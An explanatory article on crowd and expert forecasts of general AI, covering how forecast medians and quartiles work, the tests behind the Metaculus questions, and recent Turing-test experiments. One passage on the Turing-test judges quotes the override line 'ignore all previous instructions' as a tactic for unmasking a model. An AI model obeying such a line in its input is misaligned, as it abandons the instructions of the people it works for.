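# Crowd and expert forecasts of the first weakly general and general AI, 2020 to 2026

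## What a forecast of general AI consists of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for an AI system that can do most of the mental work people do, rather than one job such as playing chess. People disagree about what would count as AGI and when it will arrive. Since 2020, Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts of world events, has collected predictions of when two versions will arrive. Weakly general AI, the easier one, is a single program that passes four tests: a short conversation in which it must pass for a human (a Turing test), a language test, a school mathematics exam and a video game. The first general AI has to pass harder tests, including a physical assembly task and a long conversation with judges who try to expose the machine. On 26 October 2026, the Metaculus crowd's forecast was 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for the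 first general AI.

Large surveys of AI experts, which define the milestone in their own ways, give dates in the 2040s or later. One small team of modellers expects that by 2027 AI will be able to replace a company's human researchers. Each of these dates summarises a fuller forecast.

### Reading a forecast of a date

A date of 8 November 2030 does not mean that anyone expects an announcement on that day. It is one point on a probability distribution, which divides 100% of probability among all the times at which the event could happen. Take an invented forecaster, Ana, who allows only seven possible years for the arrival of general AI. (Real forecasts cover every date in a range, but seven years keep the arithmetic short.)

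| Year of arrival | Ana's probability for that year | Chance that it has happened by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 10% |
| 2029 | 25% | 35% |
| 2030 | 10% | 45% |
| 2031 | 10% | 55% |
| 2035 | 20% | 75% |
| 2050 | 15% | 90% |
| 2100 | 10% | 100% |

The median date is the date by which a forecast gives a 50% chance that the event has happened. Ana's is 2031, because her running total is 45% at the end of 2030 and 55% a year later. The quartile dates mark 25% and 75% in the same way, and hers are 2029 and 2035. In a forecast that covers every date, half of the probability lies between the two quartiles, with a quarter before them and a quarter after.

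Ana's most likely single year, the mode, is 2029, but she gives it only a 25% chance, so a prediction of 2029 would probably be wrong. Her mean, which weights each year by its probability, is about 2041. This is ten years after the median and later than the upper quartile, largely because of the tenth of her probability in the last row, at 2100. If she moves that tenth to 2200, the mean rises to about 2051, while the median, mode and both quartiles stay the same. If she moves it to "never", her forecast has no mean, but its median is still 2031. This is a good reason to report medians for an event with no natural last date.

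It also means that a journalist could report 2029, 2031 or 2041 from Ana's table and be accurate each time. The same thing can happen with real forecasts. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, on the play-money betting site Manifold, is a copy of the Metaculus question about general AI. It displays an "expected" year, which is a mean, and in one undated reading that year was 2036. The Metaculus figure of 2030 is a median, so the two forecasts differ in the statistic used as well as in the crowd.

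The Metaculus forecasts are skewed toward later dates, like Ana's. In the October reading for general AI, the quartile dates were 26 March 2028 and October 2036. The lower quartile is about two years and seven months before the median, and the upper is almost six years after it. For weakly general AI, the quartiles were 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029, so the lower one had already passed when Metaculus showed it. A quartile can fall in the past without any mistake, because some forecasters may think that an existing system would already pass the tests, and others may not have updated an old forecast.

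The forecasts have a long, thin tail beyond the upper quartile. In August 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) showed 2.3% of the crowd's probability after 2200, while *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) showed 1.4% after 2199. Taken literally, these figures make the easier milestone, weakly general AI, more likely to remain out of reach for nearly two centuries. But the two questions have different pools of forecasters, and a difference of about one percentage point at the far end of the range is weak evidence for that conclusion.

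*My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives one person's forecast of a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, where AGI means AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The post also explains why the forecast has a tail of late dates. It has specific arguments for dates somewhat later than the median, for instance that a shortage of computing power around 2028 may slow progress. For dates after 2045, the main reason is a residual worry about being fundamentally wrong about everything. Allowing for that kind of error mostly moves the forecast later, because AGI could arrive a century after the expected date but only a few years before it, since it has not arrived yet.

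### Who makes the forecasts

Metaculus is a forecasting site open to anyone who chooses to take part. About 1,800 people have forecast the date of weakly general AI, and about 1,900 have forecast the date of general AI. For each question, the site calculates a single forecast from all the individual ones, which it calls the community prediction. Some of the forecasters know a great deal about AI, while others are simply keen on forecasting.

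Surveys, by contrast, ask people with expertise in the subject. AI Impacts, a research group, invites researchers who have published at leading AI venues. The analysis of the latest round covered 1,580 of them, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The main question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point when unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents' combined estimate of the year in which the chance of HLMI reaches 50% was 2042. AI Impacts published this figure, the newest in the series, in September 2026, but the researchers had answered almost two years earlier, in December 2024.

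A standing panel can be quicker. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) and regularly asks it new questions. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes LEAP as a monthly record of the views of leading AI scientists, people in industry and policy researchers. The panel also includes members of the public and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Returning to the same panel makes it more likely that a change in the answers comes from people changing their minds rather than from a different set of people replying. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the panel's AGI forecasts from spring 2026.

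When many people answer, "median" can also mean the middle of their individual median dates. If three experts have median dates of 2029, 2035 and 2060, the median expert's date is 2035. That figure doesn't show how uncertain each expert is, and a group of very uncertain people can still produce a single date.

The last kind of forecaster is a small team that sets out its reasoning in a model. The AI Futures Project is the best-known example here. Its milestones concern AI that speeds up AI research. One is the automated coder, AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to forecast it from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. They estimate how fast the extra speed is doubling and extend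 the trend to the level an automated coder would provide. Readers can change an assumption they reject and see how the date changes, which they can't do with a survey. But the whole forecast depends on the judgement of the few people who choose the model.

The team's newest forecast is of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a SAR at some point in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much. The forecast therefore excludes futures in which companies or governments do so, and a reader who thinks such a slowdown fairly likely should expect a later date.

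None of these groups is clearly more credible than the rest. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the forecasters as "different groups of experts with different weaknesses" and calls none of their forecasts especially reliable.

### Why "AGI" needs criteria first

A probability distribution over dates has to refer to a specific event, and "AGI" does not yet name one. Forecasters often call their expected dates "timelines", and the blogger Zvi complains in *Quickly, There's No Time* that different people use the word while talking about different milestones. If one person says 2027 and another says 2045, they may disagree about the future, or they may expect the same future but mean different machines by "AGI".

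In October 2026, Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital predicted "AGI 2027", the last of nine predictions for the coming twelve months in his annual *State of AI Report*. He grades his predictions a year later and is fairly strict, counting every condition when a prediction has several, including the hard ones. By his own marking, two of the previous year's ten came true, five came partly true and three failed. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that "AGI 2027" comes with no definition, so there is nothing to grade it against. Benaich will therefore have to decide what he meant by it when he grades it the following year.

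Resolution criteria are the written conditions that determine when and how a forecasting question is settled. They ensure beforehand that everyone is forecasting the same event, and afterwards they let somebody with no stake in the answer check whether it happened. Without that check, nobody can score the forecasters or build a record of their accuracy. LEAP's organisers wrote their questions with this in mind. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) gives the example of forecasting when self-driving cars will account for 20% of American ride-hailing trips, which anyone with the right statistics could settle.

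General AI is harder to define, and the Metaculus questions define it with tests. The question on weakly general AI is meant to narrow the "stunning diversity of opinion" in published expert surveys, according to its background text, which Our World in Data (2023) reproduces. The text defines an AI system as a single unified software system, which rules out a collection of separate programs with one skill each. The criteria for general AI are detailed. For example, the conversation test lasts two hours, and the participants may send each other images and audio files as well as text.

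A forecast question can leave it to experts to decide whether general AI has arrived. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* was a betting market that would pay out if weak AGI had arrived and industry experts agreed that it had. One would-be bettor refused to take part because they considered industry experts biased. The objection seems right, because the rule didn't specify which experts would count, how many had to agree or who would ask them.

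[Correction to the last sentence above, which came out garbled. It should read: "The objection has force, because the rule left open which experts would count, how many had to agree and who would ask them."]

A system might pass precise tests and still disappoint. The creator of Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* worries that a rigid model, unable to develop new abilities, could meet the Metaculus criteria for general AI. Bettors in that very small market put the chance that the criteria are too weak at 76%. The market pays out according to whether its creator feels comfortable calling the system that passes AGI, which no outsider can check. A Metaculus date is therefore a date for passing the tests, and it is evidence about anything broader only to the extent that the tests are good.

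Criteria also have to separate what AI can do from what people use it for. Astral Codex Ten gives a 50% chance that fewer than ten years will pass between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. Two forecasters who agree on every technical point could still name dates a decade apart if one is predicting when AI will be able to do the work and the other when it will be used to do it.

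### The latest medians

Each row below forecasts a different event, so a difference between dates is not in itself a disagreement. Lee summarises LEAP's definition of AGI as AI that beats a top-10% expert at 90% of non-physical tasks and costs at most five times as much as a person.

| Forecaster | Event | Latest median | Date of the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus crowd | First weakly general AI | 3 September 2027 | 26 October 2026 |
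| Metaculus crowd | First general AI | 8 November 2030 | 26 October 2026 |
| AI Impacts' survey, as reported by Portfolio | HLMI: machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 | December 2024 |
| LEAP experts, as reported by Lee | AGI: better than top experts at most non-physical tasks | 2050 | 20 April to 11 May 2026 |
| AI Futures Project, from Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher, if nobody deliberately slows development | During 2027 | 10 November 2026 |

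## The tests that define weakly general AI

Metaculus question 3479, about weakly general AI, opened on 18 January 2020 under the title *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. Its author admitted that its tests set an "arguably somewhat lower bar" than another Metaculus question about machines matching humans. By 2023, Metaculus had changed the title to "weakly general AI" and replaced "an artificial general intelligence" with "AI system" in the definition. The four tests kept their wording, so people who forecast in early 2020 and people who forecast now have almost the same target.

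The author thought that a typical college-educated person could easily do all four:

- reliably pass a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize";
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a language test on which people also score 90% or more;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, using only images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data;
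- learn the Atari video game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

A single "unified" system has to do all of this.

### The Turing test

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was a contest of this kind. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* explains that to win the silver prize, a program had to convince the judges that the human was the AI. Metaculus' wording doesn't specify the length of the conversation or put a figure on "reliably". *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only adversarial one. Unlike a fixed exam, a judge can look for a weakness and change tactics after finding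 one.

The best-known evidence that AI can pass the Turing test comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), which reports an experiment with five-minute conversations. Jones and Bergen released their first results in March 2025. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid volunteers from the research site Prolific. Each judge chatted on a split screen with one person and one AI system, then picked the one that seemed human. Across 1,023 games, the median game had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes.

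Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of its games and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56%, where random guessing would give 50%. Both models had instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With a plainer prompt, which gave some background information and an instruction to convince the judge, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games and LLaMa 38%. Jones and Bergen argue that this doesn't invalidate the result, since every AI system needs some instruction and a language model without any would admit to being one. The Metaculus conditions don't restrict prompts.

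A score near 50% can be hard to interpret, because inattentive judges would produce it too. To check for this, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. It won 23% of its games, so the judges could usually recognise a poor imitation. This makes a good score from GPT-4.5 more impressive.

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 15-minute conversations and 205 new participants. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa won 56% and ELIZA won 17%. The judges exchanged nearly three times as many messages as in the five-minute test but were not reliably better at spotting the language models.

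Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, removed the time limit and ran the test in Finnish. They expected the model, ChatGPT 5.2, to do worse because Finnish is much rarer than English in training data and everyday Finnish differs considerably from the written language. They also let the model write its own instructions. Games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. In the end, 17 of the 36 judges identified the human, 16 mistook the machine for the human and three were undecided.

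That is very close to chance, but 36 is a small sample, and the reported average and spread are also compatible with judges who are right about two-thirds of the time. Segersven and Henttonen counted the model as passing if accuracy didn't differ significantly from chance, which makes a smaller experiment easier to pass. Their result supports Jones and Bergen's but isn't enough to establish the claim on its own.

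*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) treats GPT-4.5's score of 73% as suspicious in itself, arguing that a machine should never outperform humans at being human, so the best possible score is 50%. Jones and Bergen reply that judges compare each player with their own idea of a person, and some real people fit that idea better than others. They add that the human players might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old. On this view, GPT-4.5 passed by meeting the judges' expectations better than most of its human opponents did, which is a narrower achievement than the percentage suggests.

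Jones and Bergen's test falls short of the Metaculus condition mainly in its choice of judges. The site's administrators read the condition as an adversarial test with "reasonably well informed judges", because judges in past Loebner contests had asked the chatbots Winograd questions. Jones and Bergen used ordinary people, who made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most accurate judges typed something strange or tried to override the model's instructions with a line such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few judges did so, and those who did may have been better at the game anyway.

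Experts might not do much better. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, participants who said they knew more about language models were no more accurate. In the Finnish games, judges who took colloquial language as a sign of humanity were wrong more often than right. Judges did better when they probed for known weaknesses of AI, but they did this in only 24 of the 178 rounds of questions, and the improvement could be due to chance. Segersven and Henttonen also describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or training discipline. Current models seem to pass a Turing test with lay judges, but it is unclear whether they would reliably pass one with judges who know their weaknesses.

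### The language and mathematics tests

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader can resolve only by knowing something about the world. In "Maria gave Joan an umbrella because she had a spare," "she" is Maria. If the ending is changed to "because she had forgotten hers," "she" is Joan, although the grammar is the same. Each pronoun has two candidates, so guessing scores about 50%. Winogrande, the example that Metaculus gives, is a larger collection of such problems.

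Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, counts the Winograd condition as met. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he wrote in February 2026 that GPT-3 had passed the Winograd test, GPT-4 the SAT and GPT-4.5 a weak Turing test, which left only the Atari game. But GPT-3 did not pass by OpenAI's own 2020 figures, which were just under 90% on the original Winograd schemas and about 78% on Winogrande. Much stronger models have appeared since, and it would be surprising if none of them could reach 90%.

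The SAT condition requires only a modest score. Metaculus notes that 600 put a student at the 75th percentile in 2016, and OpenAI reported 700 out of 800 for GPT-4 in 2023. The limit of fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data is more troublesome. It is there because a system that has memorised old papers may be recalling answers rather than working them out. Other mathematics problems are allowed if they are "arguably distinct" from SAT exams.

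The mathematics is probably the easiest part of the question for a current model, but the limit on SAT exams in its training data may be the hardest condition to prove. Companies train language models on huge amounts of text from the web, where old SAT papers and their answers are easy to find. A developer would have to search its training data for full and partial copies and decide how many fragments make an exam. Nobody outside the company could check the count. A lab could meet the purpose of the limit by testing its model on a new paper written in the old format, but a strict reader could still object that the training data contained too many exams.

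### Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves through a pyramid of rooms, collecting keys to open doors and avoiding traps. Some rooms are dark until the player finds a torch. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), the first level has 24 rooms, but a player can finish it after visiting 15 if they collect three of the four keys and save two for near the end. An AI can therefore complete the level without visiting nine of its rooms, and even a high score doesn't show that it meets the Metaculus condition.

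The game tests exploration when rewards are rare. A program that learns by trial and error needs some success to learn from, and in this game it can play for a long time without any.

Specialist programs can find every room, but they are slow. *TopoExplore* (2026) reports that an exploration program called Go-Explore reached the last of the 24 rooms in 62% of runs. The median successful run took 42 million frames, or about 194 hours at the console's 60 frames a second, almost twice the 100 hours that Metaculus allows. Go-Explore typically found its fifth room in under five hours and spent most of its time on the rest. Even a faster version would meet only one of the four conditions, because it couldn't sit an exam or hold a conversation.

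General models have the opposite problem. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) reports results for GPT-4o on seven difficult Atari games, without training on them. In Montezuma's Revenge, the model correctly identified the key as a goal but consistently failed to carry out the moves needed to get it. It had to infer motion from images, and a plan to jump over a trap fails if the jump is mistimed.

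Newer models play games much better than GPT-4o. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* described an enthusiast's experiment with Portal, a puzzle game set in three-dimensional rooms. GPT-6 Astra took about 24 hours to finish the game, but it spent most of that time thinking while the game was paused. With the pauses edited out, the recording lasts about two hours. Metaculus's time limit applies to the equivalent of real-time play, which seems to permit such pauses. However, the enthusiast's software also told Astra where its character was, whereas the Metaculus condition allows "just visual inputs".

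Another clue comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra kept compact notes on objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans as it played. Similar notes would help a player of Montezuma's Revenge keep track of keys and unexplored doors. However, the puzzles don't test split-second timing, which GPT-4o had trouble with.

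The computer scientist Julian Togelius and his colleagues are more sceptical of language models as players. In a paper covered by Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, they wrote that a language model will almost certainly fail at a game it hasn't seen before. They wrote this before GPT-6 Astra came out, and the claim is less relevant to Montezuma's Revenge because the game is decades old and anyone can look up a map of it. Metaculus limits the number of SAT exams in the training data but not the number of maps or walkthroughs, so a model could have learned the layout of the rooms in training.

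Forecasters can easily misjudge this game. A smaller Metaculus question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge*, concerns a system that learns it in under 30 minutes. In an undated reading, the question's 59 forecasters had a median date of June 2025 and an upper quartile of August 2026. Both dates have passed, and Mollick still listed the much easier 100-hour version as unmet in February 2026.

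### Meeting every condition with one system

Mollick's three passes come from three different models. Even if all three were undisputed, they wouldn't show a weakly general AI, because a single system has to pass every test. Metaculus gives examples of what it means by "unified", such as a system that can explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, or report its progress and identify objects while it plays the game. The question's author meant this only to exclude something like a chatbot joined to Go-Explore, not to add a test of introspection.

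This clause was a serious obstacle in 2020, when separate programs handled language and games. It is a smaller one now that the same model can read an exam page, discuss its answer and control a game. But it does affect the probabilities. The arrival date for weakly general AI can't be earlier than the latest of the dates on which AI first meets each condition, and it will be later still if different systems get there first. If T is the arrival date and T₁ to T₄ are the dates for the four tests, then for any year y:

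P(T ≤ y) ≤ the smallest of P(T₁ ≤ y), P(T₂ ≤ y), P(T₃ ≤ y) and P(T₄ ≤ y)

The chance of passing all the tests by a given year can't exceed the chance of passing the hardest one by then. It is usually lower, and how much lower depends on whether the tests tend to be passed together.

Suppose that a forecaster, Ben, considers what one leading model will have done by the end of 2027. He gives it a 70% chance of passing the Turing test, 95% for the Winograd test, 95% for the SAT and 60% for Montezuma's Revenge. If the four results are independent, so that success on one tells him nothing about the others, he multiplies:

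0.70 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.60 ≈ 0.38

Ben thinks that the model will probably pass each test, yet he should put the chance of passing all four at 38%.

Independence between the four results is a poor assumption, because a lab that prepares its model for these tests will raise its chances on all of them. If no lab prepares, the chances are lower on all four. Suppose Ben thinks these two situations are equally likely, and that the four results are independent within each one.

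| Test passed by the end of 2027 | If a lab prepares for the tests | If no lab does | Ben's overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Winograd test | 100% | 90% | 95% |
| SAT mathematics | 100% | 90% | 95% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| All four | 81% | 12% | 47% |

His chances for the individual tests are the same as before, but his chance for all four has risen from 38% to 47%. With the strongest possible correlation, a model that could pass Montezuma's Revenge, the hardest test, would always pass the rest. His chance for all four would then be 60%, the same as his chance for Montezuma's Revenge alone.

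The effect on median dates can be large. If Ben's median for each of the four tests were the end of 2027, and the tests were independent, he would give only a 6% chance that all four would be passed by then. His median for weakly general AI would be considerably later than for any single test. Because all four tests must be passed, a forecaster who agrees with the Metaculus crowd's median of 3 September 2027 has to give each one at least a 50% chance of being passed by that date, including the Turing test with informed judges and exploring the whole pyramid in Montezuma's Revenge.

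### How the question gets settled

Under the original procedure, someone can settle the question by demonstrating directly that a system meets the criteria, or its developers can settle it by making a "confident credible statement" that an existing system can meet them. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts decide by majority vote. The author must choose the experts in good faith.

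The arrival date is the day the developers, or anyone else, first publicly described the system and its capabilities. If the three voters decided in 2028 that a model described in September 2026 had met the conditions, the question would resolve to September 2026. This gives forecasters another reason to put some probability on past dates.

These rules help to explain how the question can stay open when most of its parts look finished. Nobody routinely runs the tests together. Jones and Bergen study conversation, game researchers study games, and an AI company has little to gain from testing its newest model on an Atari game from the 1980s. The annual Loebner Prize has lapsed, so somebody would have to organise a comparable test with suitable judges. Only a developer could verify the SAT clause.

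A developer's statement could settle much of this, because the rules don't require the company to publish a full set of results. But the statement would have to be credible, and one that glossed over the training data or the judges would invite a dispute. The three voters would then have to choose between the letter of the conditions and their evident purpose. Reasonable experts could disagree, for example, about whether to accept a model that did very well on a newly written SAT but had 50 old ones in its training data. A forecast on this question therefore depends partly on how the forecaster expects the voters to read it, and some forecasters who expect a late date may be expecting a strict reading.

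### Claims that general AI has already arrived

Some people think the argument is out of date. On 6 September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" about GPT-6 Astra. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* by the consultancy Forrester. Forrester agrees that Huang's post was closer to marketing than measurement, but it also criticises Marcus for turning to a list of ten requirements, several of which it thinks describe something nearer to superintelligence.

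A group of academics had made a much more careful case in the journal *Nature* early in the year, arguing that current systems already have general intelligence, the Czech news site EuroZprávy reported. Their evidence included GPT-4.5's 73% in the Turing test, gold-medal performances in mathematical olympiads, help with proving theorems, and scientific hypotheses that experiments later confirmed. In their view, general intelligence means sufficient breadth and depth across areas such as mathematics, language and science. It doesn't require perfection or mastery of every field, a standard Albert Einstein and Marie Curie would have failed.

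That last argument works against definitions that no person could meet, but it is weaker against broader ones. *How to test for artificial general intelligence*, a column published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task that a human can. Einstein couldn't do every such task, but humans collectively can, and that is arguably a fair comparison for a machine that many companies hope will replace workers in every office job. The column also calls the Turing test insufficient as a sign of human-level intelligence. Jones and Bergen similarly suggest that their test measures how humanlike a system seems rather than how intelligent it is. The 73% result is therefore one of the weaker parts of the *Nature* group's case, and the results in mathematics and science are stronger.

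The group cites a March 2025 survey in which 76% of leading researchers thought scaling up current approaches alone was unlikely to produce AGI. It argues that so many specialists disagree with it because of inconsistent definitions, fear of being replaced and commercial interests. Inconsistent definitions are a plausible explanation, since the researchers may have had a harder milestone in mind. Fear and commercial interests could bias people in either direction, and we can't tell from either whether the researchers were wrong.

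Even if the *Nature* group is right, the Metaculus question doesn't resolve. The group treats school exams and ordinary conversation as the most basic level of its evidence, and current models probably satisfy the corresponding Metaculus tests in substance. But the group also argues that motor ability is separate from intelligence, citing the physicist Stephen Hawking as an example. By that reasoning, mistiming a jump is weak evidence that a model lacks intelligence if it understands where to jump, but the Metaculus rules still require the model to reach the other rooms.

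## The tests that define the first general AI

Metaculus opened question 5121, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, on 23 August 2020. A single unified system again has to pass four tests, all of which at least some humans must be able to complete. In the wording that Manifold copied for its own market, Metaculus requires the system to:

- "reliably" pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the participants can send text, images and audio files;
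- assemble a model car, a 1:8 scale Ferrari 312 T4 from about 2021 or its equivalent, working autonomously from human-readable instructions and with suitable robot hardware;
- score at least 75% in every subject of a large multiple-choice test, and at least 90% on average;
- solve at least 90.0% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming problems, counting only its first answer to each.

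These criteria can't be the original text, because the multiple-choice test appeared in September 2020 and APPS in May 2021. The earliest forecasters were therefore predicting a somewhat different event. Current models could probably pass those two tests, but it is more doubtful that they could pass the long conversation and model car tests.

### The multiple-choice and programming tests

The multiple-choice test is MMLU, which covers 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who created it, estimated that experts answering in their own fields would average about 90%. The Metaculus threshold is therefore roughly what a panel of specialists would score, and few people, if any, could reach it alone. OpenAI reported averages slightly above 90% for its o1 models in 2024.

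A system with perfect knowledge of a subject could miss the 75% minimum, because some of MMLU's official answers are wrong. A team led from the University of Edinburgh checked a sample in 2024 and found errors in 57% of the virology questions. Metaculus has since removed the minimum, possibly because of the faulty answers. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, a copy of the page from 26 February 2026, gives only the 90% average. The new rule is much more lenient toward uneven systems, since one that scored 92% in 56 subjects and zero in the last would still average just over 90%.

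A narrower Metaculus question, *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions* (2020), covers only MMLU. In November 2025, the median forecast from its 91 forecasters was 5 January 2026, more than a year after OpenAI's results. If that question kept the 75% minimum, MMLU's virology questions could explain the delay.

APPS uses "strict" accuracy, under which a program must pass every test case for a problem. Only the first answer counts, so a model with a 60% chance of solving each problem would score 60%. It would score about 99% if it could submit five independent attempts and keep the best. The language models of 2021 solved fewer than 1% of the interview-level problems. AI companies now prefer harder programming tests and rarely publish APPS scores, so it is hard to confirm that a current model reaches 90%. Much of the remaining risk of failure comes from possible errors in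 APPS itself. If more than a tenth of the problems had test cases that reject correct programs, no system could reach 90% without cheating.

### Two hours with a hostile judge

Metaculus calls a Turing test adversarial if the judges are told to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants and to try to identify the machine. The judges don't have to be experts, and there is no fixed pass mark. One demonstration is enough if the site's administrators consider the test well designed, so they largely control how hard this condition is to meet.

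The extra time in a two-hour test may help judges less than a simple calculation suggests. In the five-minute games in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), the AI typically sent about four messages. At that pace it would send about 114 in two hours. If every message had an independent 1% chance of giving the AI away, the judge would catch it in 4% of the five-minute games and 68% of the two-hour ones. But in later 15-minute games, judges weren't reliably better at spotting the language models. Either the models rarely made revealing mistakes, or the judges didn't recognise them.

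Longer tests have given mixed results elsewhere. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (Temtsin et al.) reports that judges with no time limit identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine 97% of the time. In the Finnish games, which also had no time limit, judges did about as well as chance against a newer model. The experiments used different models, languages and instructions, so we can't tell which of these explains the gap, but the results suggest that more time alone won't enable judges to identify a recent model.

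The design of the test may matter more. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* also compares an easy test with a harder one. In the easy test, participants chatted with one partner for two minutes. In the harder one, they had five minutes to compare a person and an AI side by side, and both the participant and the person earned a bonus if the participant chose correctly. Against a model instructed to act human, participants' accuracy was 44% in the easy test and 71% in the harder one.

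This comparison isn't entirely fair, because every partner in the easy test was an AI. A participant who always answered "AI" would have scored 100%, while a random guess in the harder test had a 50% chance of being right. The model, Llama 3.2 1B, was also tiny, and a stronger one might have passed both tests. The bonus is still a good idea for an adversarial test, because people who want the judge to recognise them will volunteer evidence that they are human.

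Judges could also make better use of what they share with the human participant. Dolan (2026) notes in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that the students in Jones and Bergen's experiments did slightly better than the online volunteers, perhaps because they could ask about their own campus. Dolan lists tests with computer scientists as judges as a possibility for future research. No one has yet run such tests for two hours, so the evidence on this condition is still indirect.

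Judges can also use the sound of a voice to tell an AI from a person. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded 28 people in conversation with nine AI systems that listen and reply in speech. Most recordings lasted 20 to 60 seconds. In an online game, 397 participants made 2,968 judgments about whether a speaker was human. They judged the AI systems to be human 7% to 31% of the time, depending on the system, compared with 87% for real people speaking English and 70% for real people speaking Chinese. The systems' logic and memory were close to human level, but their intonation was too regular, they stressed the wrong words, and they rarely said "um" or took an audible breath.

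Familiarity with AI helped these listeners, although it had not helped Jones and Bergen's judges. The most familiar listeners were right 78.8% of the time and the least familiar 64.2%. Li and colleagues expect passing to become harder as the public gets used to AI, so a system that could fool judges today might not fool judges in 2030.

In one respect, the speech results probably overstate how hard the Metaculus condition is. Metaculus allows audio files, so a system could write its reply first and then take time to generate the recording. Scripted synthetic speech passed as human more often than most of the nine systems did, though less often than real people. Li and colleagues had collected their judgments by September 2025, and speech systems may have improved since.

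But their listeners couldn't ask questions, whereas a live judge could request a whispered tongue-twister or a photograph of the participant's left shoe next to a spoon. A person with a phone could send the photograph within a minute, but a machine would have to generate a convincing one and keep the shoe, floor and light consistent in every later picture for the rest of the two hours.

A capable model might also fail because its developer never prepared it to pass. Many public chatbots disclose that they are AI when asked, and they refuse dangerous requests in a recognisable style. A developer would have to build a version that pretends to be human for two hours, and has little commercial reason to do so.

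A bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor uses a similar test, in which judges also interview each participant for two hours. In November 2025, play-money markets listed on Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* gave AI a 52% to 55% chance of passing it by the end of 2029. Those odds put the median date for this test less than a year before the Metaculus crowd's median for all four tests, although the odds are almost a year older than the Metaculus forecast.

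### Building the model car

The Ferrari is a hobby kit with many small parts. A robot has to match each step of the instructions to the pieces in front of it, pick them up without damaging them and fit them together in the right order. Some mistakes will show up only much later, when another part doesn't fit.

Robots have assembled simpler things. In 2018, researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore used two industrial arms to build the frame of an IKEA chair. The arms took about nine minutes, after about eleven minutes of computer planning. But the researchers had programmed the order of the steps, which the AI must work out itself under the Metaculus condition.

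More recent robots learn their movements instead of following a program for each one. In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence described a robot model that could fold laundry in real homes, make espresso and put together cardboard boxes. Practice on the job roughly halved its failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. These tasks require more varied skills than assembling the chair did. But folding a box takes far fewer steps than building the Ferrari, and the robot repeats the same job many times.

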